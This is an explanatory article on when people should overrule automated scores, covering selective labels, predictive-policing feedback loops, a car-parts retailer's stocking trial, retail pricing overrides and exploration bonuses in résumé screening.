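# Human exceptions to automated scores, and how scoring systems entrench past patterns

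## How automated scoring learns from its own decisions

Automated scoring uses a model or formula to give each case a number that determines, or helps determine, what happens to it. Lenders have scored loan applicants for decades. Employers now score job applicants, some American courts score defendants awaiting trial, and video platforms score clips before anyone sees them. The score usually predicts an outcome, such as repayment or good work, from a record of past cases. People in many organisations can overrule the score, and whether they should has long been disputed. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the record used to produce the score depends in part on the organisation's own earlier decisions.

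### Scores, cut-offs and overrides

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a simple structure that most such systems share. A developer takes past cases with known features and outcomes and fits a function that predicts the outcome of a new case from its features. A decision rule then turns the prediction into an action. The simplest rule accepts a case if the prediction (the score) exceeds a threshold τ (the cut-off) and otherwise rejects it. The default decision is what happens to a case if nobody intervenes. A lender with a cut-off of 50% will, by default, turn away an applicant whose predicted chance of repaying is 48%.

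An override is a person's decision that departs from the default. A loan officer can approve an applicant whom the rule would deny, or deny one whom the rule would approve. The first kind of override adds an outcome to the record that the lender would otherwise never have seen, while the second leaves out one that the lender would have seen. An organisation's exception path is its set of rules for who may make overrides, on what grounds, how many, and with what written record.

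People override scores for different reasons. Some have outside information, which is relevant knowledge the model lacks. A firm without such information may still accept an exploratory case, partly to learn how cases of its kind turn out. It may also accept a strategic case, which serves a goal the score does not measure, such as entering a new market. The reason for an override affects how its result should be judged. An exploratory case that fails may still have been worth accepting, whereas a manager whose outside information keeps proving wrong probably had none.

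### Unusual cases and the broken leg

An unusual case tends to get a low or unreliable score, partly because of sampling error. A success rate estimated from n similar cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. For a true rate of 65%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with ten past cases and 1.5 points with a thousand. Many models reduce this error by using data from the nearest familiar cases, but this introduces a different distortion. If nearly all the successful employees in a firm's files have a degree, an applicant without one will resemble the unsuccessful employees or nobody at all, and the files will contain little evidence on whether the degree made the difference.

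The files are also incomplete. Baumann lists missing variables among the causes of imperfect prediction, along with measurement errors and biases carried over from past decisions. An applicant may have run a family business for ten years, but that experience cannot raise the score if the form has no place for it. Such gaps probably affect unusual cases more, since whoever designed the form had ordinary cases in mind.

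The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* gave the standard example of a fact that only a person knows. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. The 90% no longer holds. The equation has no term for broken legs and could hardly have one, because too few people in any data set break a leg on the relevant day for anyone to estimate the effect. The same book compared formulas with clinicians and found that the formulas usually did at least as well, so Meehl was not defending intuition in general. The broken leg is a good reason to override the equation because anyone can check it and its effect on the outcome is close to certain. Other people can't check a loan officer's sense that an applicant seems reliable, and its bearing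 on repayment is much less certain.

The broken leg is also a fact about one person, and it makes an otherwise sound score wrong in that person's case. With an unfamiliar kind of case, the score may be wrong for the whole kind, and quite possibly nobody inside or outside the organisation knows better. Somebody has to find out, and the default decision may make that harder.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

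A court must grant bail to learn whether a defendant will commit a new offence before trial, and a lender must extend credit to learn whether an applicant will repay. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses both examples to introduce the problem of selective labels. In machine learning, a label is the known outcome of a past case, and labels are selective when they exist only for the cases that somebody accepted.

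A firm might have ten past cases of an unfamiliar kind, four of them successes. It estimates a 40% success rate, which is below its 50% cut-off, so it rejects such cases by default. But the true rate is 65%. The firm was unlucky, though not extremely so, since ten cases with that true rate yield four or fewer successes about one time in ten. Because the firm now accepts no such cases, its tally stays at four out of ten each year, however many apply. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

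If the firm now accepts twenty of them as exceptions, thirteen will succeed on average. The estimate then becomes 17 out of 30, or 57%, which is above the cut-off, and from then on the system accepts such cases by default. But the estimate rises above 50% only if at least twelve of the twenty succeed, and the chance of that is about 76%. Roughly one time in four, the firm would run the trial and still go on rejecting a good kind of case.

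If the pessimistic estimate was right, the exceptions lose the firm some successes. Had the true rate been 35%, about seven of the twenty would have succeeded, and the estimate would have moved to 11 out of 30, or 37%. Twenty familiar cases, which succeed 60% of the time, would have produced twelve successes, so the trial would have lost the firm about five. If the new kind is good, it succeeds 65% of the time rather than 60%, which gains the firm one extra success in every twenty places. The firm would need about a hundred such places to make up for one failed trial. Whether to experiment therefore depends on how many more cases of the kind are likely to come and on the odds that they are better than estimated.

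Overly optimistic estimates tend to correct themselves. If seven of the first ten cases had succeeded in a kind whose true success rate is 35%, the firm would keep accepting such cases, see more failures, and lower its estimate. Only pessimistic errors last, so over many unfamiliar kinds the firm accumulates wrongful rejections with nothing to offset them. This continuing loss of good new options is structural drag.

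Selective labels also make the usual check on a score unreliable. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy measured on observed outcomes can overstate true accuracy where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. Suppose a firm accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 420 of those accepted succeed. It can report that 70% of its acceptances were right, but it doesn't know how the 400 rejected applicants would have done. Without further assumptions, its accuracy across all 1,000 decisions could be anywhere from 42%, if all 400 would have succeeded, to 82%, if all would have failed.

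Liu and colleagues need two assumptions to get a definite answer for general measures of accuracy and fairness. The first is that among cases with the same recorded features, acceptance is unrelated to the outcome. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance. A firm that applies its cut-off without exception violates the second assumption. Overrides based on private hunches can violate the first, because accepted cases may then differ from rejected ones in ways that the recorded features don't capture.

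### Patrols and the records they create

Selective labels arise because no outcome is recorded for people who are rejected. Police data can also mislead because police attention itself adds records. Predictive policing uses past crime records to decide where patrols go. Some of those records come from residents who call the police. Others come from officers who discover offences themselves, which they can only do where they are.

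Imagine two districts, East and West, with equal crime. Through some accident of earlier patrols, East has 60 past records and West has 40. Each day the one available patrol goes to the district with more records and adds one. After 100 days East has 160 records and West still has 40, a split of 80/20, and after 300 days the split is 90/10. Every new entry is true, in that the officers really did find a crime. The error lies in reading the entries as a comparison between the districts. (Video feeds can run a similar loop, since viewers can only watch what the platform shows them.)

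Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for the effect in Oakland, California, using drug crime. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population matched to the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

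A skewed starting record is enough to produce that result without a feedback loop. To study the loop, the researchers added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the extra crimes back into it. The forecasts increasingly concentrated on the places already targeted. The researchers wrote that the algorithm was "predicting future policing, not future crime". However, the 20% was an assumption, and nobody had measured how much additional crime a real patrol records.

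PredPol's defenders replied that the company did not forecast drug crime and used crime reports, not arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum answered that the Oakland data did include reports without an arrest. The study used drug crime because there was an outside survey to check it against. She added that residents' willingness to call the police also varies by neighbourhood, so reports are not a neutral record. This is a fair answer on bias in the starting data but a weaker one on the feedback loop, because patrols cannot inflate residents' calls if those calls do not depend on where patrols go.

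Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). They used a milder rule than the one in the East and West example, sending the patrol to each district with a probability equal to its share of the records. The rule works like drawing balls from an urn, where red balls stand for recorded crimes in one district and black balls for those in the other. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the patrol visits the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added.

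When the two districts have equal crime rates, the red share eventually settles at a random value drawn from Beta(r, b), where r and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. Starting with 60 red and 40 black balls gives a final share that averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about five points. The gap between the districts stays the same on average, whereas it grows when the patrol always goes to the district with the larger share. Because the gap does not close, the police never learn that the districts have equal crime rates.

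The distortion is worse when the districts' crime rates differ. If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, all patrols go to the second district in the long run, even though it has about 52% of the crime.

This result holds in the limit, which is very remote when the rates are so close. The two piles grow roughly like e^(0.10t) and e^(0.11t), where t is a suitably rescaled time. From an even start, one pile becomes nine times the other only when the smaller has multiplied by 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. Convergence is much faster when the rates differ more or old records fade sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of vanishing per round so that old records faded. Within 1,000 simulated days the patrols converged on the busier area, which should have had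 56.7% of them.

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding records of discovered incidents in proportion to how often police patrol each district. If patrols spend 90% of their days in one district, the police drop 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. If x is the share of patrols going to district A, and λ_A and λ_B are the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each district, surviving records arrive at the rate x·λ_A·(1 − x) from A and (1 − x)·λ_B·x from B. Both rates contain the factor x(1 − x), so their ratio is the true ratio of λ_A to λ_B. The correction only requires filtering the data that goes into the software. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol's algorithm in year-long simulations, forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio, whereas before they had varied widely from run to run. Residents' reports do not have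 the same bias, so they need separate handling. Adding them unfiltered weakens the runaway feedback but does not remove it.

The correction assumes that discoveries and reports both track true crime. Ensign and colleagues call this assumption crucial and concede that the correction may fail where it does not hold. The correction also requires patrols to visit both districts at least sometimes. Under the rule in the East and West example, patrols never go to West, so there are no new records from West to keep.

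A field trial in Los Angeles is often cited as counter-evidence. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests from an experiment in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers got a map with 20 target boxes, 500 feet on a side. A random draw decided whether PredPol's method or a police analyst had chosen the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The ethnic make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days (p = 0.70). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were no higher in two divisions and lower in the third. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company.

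The Los Angeles and Oakland results do not really contradict each other. The Los Angeles trial is good evidence on the question it was designed to test. According to The Markup (2021), a news organisation, the founders argued that the software did no worse than human analysts. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the analysts' own choices led to fair arrests. They also did not track where patrols would concentrate after long use, so they could have missed a loop. And the forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims tend to report. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), on an experiment in Pittsburgh, makes the same distinction, describing loops as a danger with victimless offences such as drug crimes, where police have more discretion, and less of one with crimes that victims report whether or not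 an officer is near.

Later work suggests that the feedback loop varies by type of offence. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied an American jurisdiction of over a million people that changed the list of crimes behind its PredPol boxes in November 2019. The software kept computing boxes from the old list without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received with similar ones that they did not. Sending officers a box cut serious property and violent crime inside it by nearly 30%. Traffic incidents, which mostly come to light when an officer makes a stop, seemed to rise, though that estimate is only marginally significant.

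Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. If a patrol deters burglary, it lowers the count that put the box on the map, and the box should tend to drop off. If it uncovers offences that would have gone unseen, the count rises and the box stays. The deterrence also differed by race, as arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in and around the boxes, with no matching fall for Black people. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so these are the effects of sending out the boxes, whether or not officers patrolled them.

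Simple methods can produce the loop too. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems*, used real crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. They compared PredPol's method with hot-spot policing, which maps where recorded crime is densest, and both produced loops. PredPol's method was more accurate on average in seven of the eight settings and left a smaller racial gap in police presence in five. In some settings, patrols drifted towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result.

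Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster than that of hot-spot maps and might overtake it in a longer run. Their figures are mixed on this, since the racial gap in police presence changed fastest under a hot-spot map built from one month of data in five settings. They also describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá, by Akpinar and colleagues, in which forecasts built only on victims' reports missed hot spots in districts where few people report crime, even though patrols had not distorted the data.

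### Exploration and exploitation

Sending a patrol to West, or accepting twenty doubtful cases, means giving up something fairly dependable today for knowledge that may be useful later. The organisation theorist James March gave the two options their usual names in a 1991 article, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Exploitation is refining and using what an organisation already does well, and exploration is searching and experimenting. March argued that organisations drift towards exploitation because its returns come sooner, with more certainty, and closer to the people who decide. Ordinary learning from results can therefore serve an organisation well in the short run but ruin it in the long run. In his simulation, members of an organisation learned from a shared code of beliefs, and the code was updated from members whose beliefs were more accurate than its own.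 Organisations whose members adopted the code slowly ended up with a better code, because unusual beliefs lasted long enough for the correct ones to be added to it. A scoring system can also make room for exploration, for example through an exploration bonus, which adds points to a score when there is little past data on that kind of case. Without such a feature, people have to admit unusual cases themselves, through whatever exception process they have.

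## A car-parts retailer: overrides on new and established products

A retailer deciding whether to keep a product faces much the same problem as a lender deciding on a loan, because a product taken off the shelf makes no more sales there. But a retailer with thousands of stores can keep the product in some, drop it from others, and see both outcomes. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reported a trial of this kind at an American car-parts retailer whose buyers could overrule a stocking tool.

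### The trial

Car parts sell slowly. *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an article from Kushwaha's university, George Mason, puts annual stock turnover in the trade at close to one, so a typical part spends about a year on the shelf. But a driver whose car has broken down will not wait for a back order, so a store without the part loses the sale. The retailer's tool scored each part by forecasting its demand in each store, using local car registrations, weather, sales records and other data. It flagged the parts with the weakest forecasts, which would be removed unless a buyer overrode the flag. Buyers overrode more than half of the flags.

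The retailer wanted to know whether the buyers had outside information or were just attached to their own judgement. So for each flagged part, about 15% of stores, chosen at random, followed the tool, and the rest followed the buyer. After 12 months, Kesavan and Kushwaha found that the overrides had reduced profitability by 5.77%, in line with research on managers who overrule hiring tests and judges who overrule risk scores. When they divided the parts by life-cycle stage, they found that overrides lowered profit on mature and declining parts but raised it on growth-stage parts, which were still new to the market. George Mason University puts that increase at more than 23%.

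### What the figures measure

The 5.77% is the difference between flagged parts under two policies, honouring the overrides and ignoring them. The researchers drew the stores separately for each part, so one store could follow the buyer on brake pads and the tool on a wiper motor. The university's article is therefore wrong to describe the figure as a difference between stores that honoured the overrides and stores that ignored them. Nor does it mean that the retailer's total profit was 5.77% lower, since the comparison excludes parts that the tool never flagged.

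The trial covered 30,731 parts, but its main results rest on 4,397 of them, across 2,815 stores. The tool had flagged each of the other parts in fewer than 30 stores, and for those the company followed the buyer's decision in every store, which left no comparison group.

Profit here is the margin on sales minus the cost of holding stock, which the retailer's management put at 25% of a part's cost. In one check, the researchers assumed that a removed part earned nothing, and removing parts was still more profitable than keeping them. The parts that buyers kept must therefore have lost money on average after holding costs.

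The published estimates also imply a rough size for the new-product group. In the researchers' units, overrides cost an average of 0.008 per part per store. They cost 0.012 on mature parts and 0.015 on declining parts, but gained 0.041 on growth-stage parts. (These are midpoints between estimates that assume holding costs of 20% and 30%.) To produce that average, growth-stage parts must have made up about 7% of the total if all the others were mature, or about 13% if all the others were declining, so the average loss mostly reflects overrides on mature and declining parts.

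When the researchers left out the most extreme 2% of profits, the gain on new parts fell from 0.041 to 0.017, so a small number of strong sellers must have accounted for much of it. A buyer could be wrong about most new parts and still earn the company money on them as a group.

The abstract presents the split by product age as a further analysis and doesn't mention planning it before the trial. This calls for caution, because researchers who divide a disappointing result in enough ways will usually find a group that looks good. However, the gain on growth-stage parts has stronger statistical support than the overall loss. The gain was significant at the 1% level in every robustness check, while the loss was significant only at the 10% level in most of them. The split has also held up in a second experiment.

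### What the buyers knew

Kesavan and Kushwaha's explanation is that the tool has little or no sales history to use for a new part, while the buyers can ask other people about demand. During a new car's warranty period, repairs go through dealerships, which get their parts from manufacturers such as Bosch, so those manufacturers see early demand that the retailer cannot. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers discuss this demand all the time.

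This is closer to Meehl's broken leg than to a hunch, since a supplier's sales to dealers are documented. The buyers' advantage may not last, because the retailer could add those sales figures to the tool if it could get them from its suppliers.

But the trial did not measure what any buyer had heard, and another possible explanation is that the tool underrated parts with short histories. If so, a rule to keep every new part might have done as well as the buyers did, without any conversations with suppliers.

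The second experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), took place at a car-parts chain where merchants could change the demand forecast before an inventory algorithm used it. For some products, the algorithm used only its own forecast. Letting merchants adjust the forecast raised profitability by 4.92% on average, and by much more for growth-stage parts. The adjustments cut the average squared forecast error on growth-stage parts from 5.98 to 2.35, but left it at about 2.25 on established parts.

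Only 521 of the 17,476 products were in the growth stage. The shares published for each group imply that the algorithm handled about 75 of them without a merchant, so a few bad forecasts could have greatly affected the comparison. The difference in forecast error is statistically significant, but not by a wide margin.

Kesavan and colleagues also worked out a condition for telling useful information from noise. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's change to it. The variance of the error after the change is

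σ_ε² + σ_η² + 2cov(ε, η).

The second term is always positive because merchants' changes vary. These changes reduce the variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −σ_η²/2, which requires merchants to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low reliably enough to offset the noise they add. Merchants who add too much noise can make the forecast worse even if they have real outside information.

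The merchants in this experiment met the condition. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance, which counts twice, was −2,065, so the variance fell by about 1,768. The average change was only 0.32, so they were not just moving every forecast in the same direction. This is evidence against the duller explanation, but it is not decisive, because these figures cover all products and the algorithm's forecasts for new ones could still have been too low.

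If the information comes from suppliers, merchants should probably do better with large suppliers, which see more of the market. Profit gains were larger with large suppliers, but forecast accuracy improved about as much with small ones. The accuracy result doesn't fit the theory well, because I would expect better information to show up in the forecast first.

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study by Jen Choi and colleagues of stocking decisions for one product category at a car-parts retailer. Managers overrode the model 48% of the time, and in 38% of all decisions they overrode it when they probably shouldn't have. They added more value where the model had little history to draw on or where demand was volatile. Yet they were only slightly more likely to override it for new parts. The odds of an override were 10% higher for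 a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, so if managers overrode 48% of recommendations on the older part, they would override about 50% on the new one.

Some of the managers' overrides reflected pressure from other people. Managers reported that independent store owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model, they cut stock 37% of the time for independent stores, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. The cuts at independent stores often removed parts that would have sold.

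*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) suggests the opposite about uncertainty. In a field experiment with about 1,888 retail products, people improved demand forecasts most when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low. Demand for new products is uncertain almost by definition. Perhaps the results differ because people can help when a supplier has a fair idea of demand that the model has no information about, but not when demand is erratic for everybody.

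*Forecast value added in demand planning*, a broader comparison by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, covered about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of products, and upward adjustments were more likely to reduce it. Keeping a part that a tool has flagged amounts to an upward adjustment, so the retailer's losses on established parts are not surprising.

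### Price overrides at three other companies

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can replace it with a deeper one. A manager's discount is the same in every country, while the algorithm's can vary. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested these overrides in two experiments. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

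The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. The company was wary of the commercial risk, so the researchers included only the worse half of the managers' overrides, as ranked by the profit margin that the company's own models predicted. They blocked a random selection of these without telling the managers. Blocking raised prices by about 30%, cut sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is large in percentage terms because the starting profit was small, with some of these products losing money at the managers' prices.

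The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides of every quality. Among the products with an override, revenue fell by 38%, and profit fell by about 13%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. Blocking the better-ranked half of overrides reduced profit by 32%, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it by about 10%, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Both experiments were short for a fashion business, where a coat that does not sell this week may need a bigger discount next month.

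Huelden and colleagues propose using the predicted margin as a filter to block overrides that are likely to do badly. This worked well in their data. They suspect that in many of the good overrides, a manager went beyond the algorithm's safety limits, such as its cap on weekly price changes, and the forecast supported the decision. But the filter relies on the same kind of forecast that people are trying to correct. It would be a poor fit for the car-parts buyers, whose overrides were most valuable where the forecast was based on the least information.

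*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) finds that Zara's managers overrode recommended prices mostly out of habit. A tool for setting clearance prices had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot in two countries. But in the winter 2010 sales, managers followed its recommendations only 61% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46% in franchise countries. The tool's median recommendation was no new markdown, while the managers' median markdown was about 20%. They were still using their old rule of thumb, cutting the price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, even though the company paid them according to revenue.

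Zara still let managers override the tool but changed what the screen showed them. Showing them a measure of their revenue had no clear effect. When Zara added their previous year's figure for comparison, franchise managers' adherence rose by 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in the other countries. This was not a randomised test, because Zara introduced each change everywhere at once. The pilot also measured the effect of the tool as a whole, not the cost of individual overrides.

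A pharmacy chain went further and gave store managers authority over prices in a field experiment. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) reports that managers began to use this authority after two months and tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive, which significantly reduced sales and revenue. The effect was strongest among less experienced managers and in stores with little competition. In follow-up laboratory experiments, participants raised prices more when they had to click to see demand information, and practice with immediate feedback seemed to reduce the problem.

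So the managers at Zalando and Zara tended to price too low, and those at the pharmacies too high. A company that knew only that people are biased would not know which way to correct them. These studies compared overrides by predicted margin, stock level and managers' experience, not by the age of the product, so they neither confirm nor refute the car-parts result.

### An exception path for new parts

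An exception path limited to new products could be quite simple. A buyer could keep a flagged part for, say, its first two years on sale, but would have to record what the supplier had said about demand. The exception would end at the age limit, or earlier if the part had sold enough for the tool to forecast demand properly. The tool's decision would stand for older parts. The company would need a strict definition of "new", or a minor change of part number could make an old part eligible again.

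The trial's estimates give a rough idea of what this would have been worth. If the profit on flagged parts is 100 when the retailer always follows the tool, it falls to about 94 when the retailer honours every override. It rises to between 102 and 104 when the retailer honours only overrides on growth-stage parts, depending on how many such parts there were. Limiting overrides in this way would therefore have earned 8 to 10 points more on flagged parts than honouring them all. Most of that gain comes from refusing overrides on established parts, and abolishing overrides altogether would have captured about six of those points.

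These numbers probably make the rule look better than it is, since they come from the same data that suggested it. A new part that stays on the shelf also builds up a sales record that the tool can use later, and one year's profit does not include that benefit.

The retailer could check the rule by continuing to ignore a random 15% of exceptions, as it did in the trial. Otherwise it could not tell if the buyers' advantage disappeared, for example because the tool had improved.

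Age may also be too narrow a criterion. In the second experiment, merchants' adjustments raised profit on high-margin established parts too. The fifth of products where adjustments helped most, which were also the highest earners, accounted for 97% of the total benefit, and a rule based only on age would have lost much of it. But the tasks differed, because those merchants corrected a forecast and left the stocking decision to the algorithm, while the buyers in the first trial vetoed the decision itself. George Mason University describes a similar division of labour that the first retailer might adopt, in which buyers choose which products to carry and the algorithm assigns them to stores.

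## Hiring: a screening score that gives credit for uncertainty

The car-parts buyers did best on new products, perhaps because suppliers could tell them about demand. A recruiter with an unusual application usually has no such source to ask, and an employer cannot hire the same person in some branches and reject them in others to compare the results. The evidence on hiring managers who overrule a test is also less encouraging than the evidence on the buyers.

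### Managers who overruled a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first several weeks in paid training. The firms gradually introduced an online test of computer skills, personality, cognitive skills and responses to work situations. An algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green (48%), yellow (32%) or red (20%). Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred.

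Locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. The test increased the average time hires stayed in the job by about 25%, so it must have provided useful information that at least some managers acted on.

The researchers then measured how often each manager went against the colours. They counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired the one with the worse colour over the one with the better colour, and divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. That makes eight exceptions, one for each green left unhired. Hiring three yellows would have made 30, so the manager's exception rate is 27%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

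A high exception rate could reflect either good information or poor judgement. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, a manager values an applicant at

(1 − k)a + kb,

where a is the applicant's value to the firm and b is something that matters only to the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression from the interview. A manager with k = 0 overrules the test only when private information about a justifies it, so that manager's exceptions improve the firm's hires. Raising k also produces more exceptions, but worse ones. The exception rate therefore cannot show which kind of manager a firm has, but the results of the hires can.

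Hires stayed about 6% less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, even in comparisons between managers at the same location with similar applicants. The test lengthened stays by about 25% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired at the same firm in a later month, so their stays could be compared more directly with those of the applicants chosen ahead of them. Green applicants passed over for red ones stayed about 14% longer than the red ones, and yellow applicants passed over for red ones stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too noisy to mean much. Managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for better work. The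 researchers had output per hour for about a quarter of hires and found no sign that exceptions raised it.

Nobody assigned exceptions at random, and the researchers could not see job offers. If every green applicant turned down a job and a yellow applicant then took it, the data would wrongly show an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely. The work was simple and solitary, and the managers did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues accept that a manager's private information may be more useful in complex jobs.

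The study also cannot separate applicants whose low scores were well supported from those whose scores rested on little evidence. The managers chose people they preferred, and nothing suggests they were trying to learn about unfamiliar kinds of worker. The study is good evidence against letting managers overrule a test whenever they like, but much weaker evidence about exploratory hiring.

### Three ways to score a résumé

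Danielle Li, one of the three researchers, later worked on a method that builds exploration into the score. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019. The jobs were in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

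Li and colleagues trained their models only on applicants the company had interviewed, to predict whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. Some screening tools instead predict which applicants a recruiter will pick, or count everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. Li and colleagues avoided these methods because both assume that recruiters' past decisions were right.

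Li, Raymond and Bergman's 2021 draft of *Hiring as Exploration* compares three models. The fixed model learns from the applications of 2016 and 2017 and never changes. The updating model starts out the same, but after every 100 applicants it learns from the results of those it selected. The exploring model also updates, and adds an exploration bonus to the score of anyone unlike the people in its data. The 2025 version of the study leaves out the fixed model.

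The exploring model uses a rule called an upper confidence bound:

score = estimate + α√((X − X̄)′V⁻¹(X − X̄)).

X is the list of an applicant's recorded features, and X̄ is the average in the training data. V measures how much those features have varied among past interviewees, and it grows as interviews accumulate. The bonus is therefore large for an applicant who differs from the average in a way that few earlier interviewees did. The researchers set α at 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval, so the score is roughly the highest estimate consistent with the data.

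Suppose a familiar applicant has an estimated 60% chance of being hired and a bonus of 0.02, while an unfamiliar one has an estimated 45% chance and a bonus of 0.20. The unfamiliar applicant gets the interview, with a total score of 0.65 against 0.62. The bonuses would be this size if the model used a single yes-or-no trait that 90 of 1,000 past interviewees had. The bonus would then be 1.96 × √(0.91/90), or about 0.20, for an applicant with the trait and 1.96 × √(0.09/910), or about 0.02, for one without it.

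The bonus shrinks as the company interviews more people with the trait. If the estimate is still 45% after 26 more interviews, the unfamiliar applicant's score falls just below the familiar applicant's. If the interviews go well, the estimate rises and such applicants no longer need the bonus. Nothing makes a manager's fondness for a certain kind of applicant shrink in this way. The bonus also changes the default decision, so no recruiter has to argue for an exception.

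### Judging applicants whom the company never interviewed

The models often select people whom the recruiters rejected, so nobody knows how those people would have done. Li and colleagues approached this problem of selective labels in three ways, each with different weaknesses.

They first looked only at applicants who had been interviewed. They trained another model to predict whom recruiters would select, and used it to rank applicants by the recruiters' preferences. They then compared applicants who were in the top half of either this ranking or the exploring model's, but not both. The company had hired 17% of those favoured only by the exploring model and 6% of those favoured only by the recruiters' ranking. This comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, whose most useful work may have been rejecting terrible applicants before the interview.

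The second method uses interviewed applicants to stand in for similar applicants who weren't interviewed. Suppose a model selects 100 theatre graduates and 100 economics graduates. The company had interviewed five of the theatre graduates and hired two, and interviewed 50 of the economics graduates and hired ten. The plain hiring rate is 12 out of 55, or 22%. But each interviewed theatre graduate represents 20 selected applicants and each interviewed economics graduate represents two, so the weighted estimate is 60 out of 200, or 30%, and the five theatre graduates carry half the weight.

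This weighting relies on the same two assumptions as Liu and colleagues' work on bail and credit. Every kind of applicant must have had some chance of an interview, and recruiters must not have based their choices on anything missing from the records. The first seems to hold, since every applicant the models selected had an estimated chance above zero. The second is plausible, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers did not.

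The third method tests that second assumption. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters granted interviews much more generously than others. If recruiters could spot weaknesses that the records miss, the strictest recruiters should have ended up with the best interviewees. But their interviewees were no more likely to get the job.

Li and colleagues also used this random assignment to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. The company hired an estimated 8.5% of those with high exploring scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. The standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The third method therefore gives stronger evidence that the recruiters had no hidden insight than it does that the model would have done better on close calls.

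### What each model selected

The table gives weighted estimates of hiring yield (the share of interviews that lead to a hire) and the make-up of those selected. The two versions of the study differ somewhat, so figures are comparable only within a version.

| | Recruiters | Fixed model | Updating model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2021 draft** | | | | |
| Hiring yield | 10% | 24% | 35% | 33% |
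| Black or Hispanic | 10% | 2% | 5% | 24% |
| Women | 35% | 42% | 40% | 48% |
| **2025 version** | | | | |
| Hiring yield | 10% | not reported | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | not reported | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | not reported | 41% | 38% |

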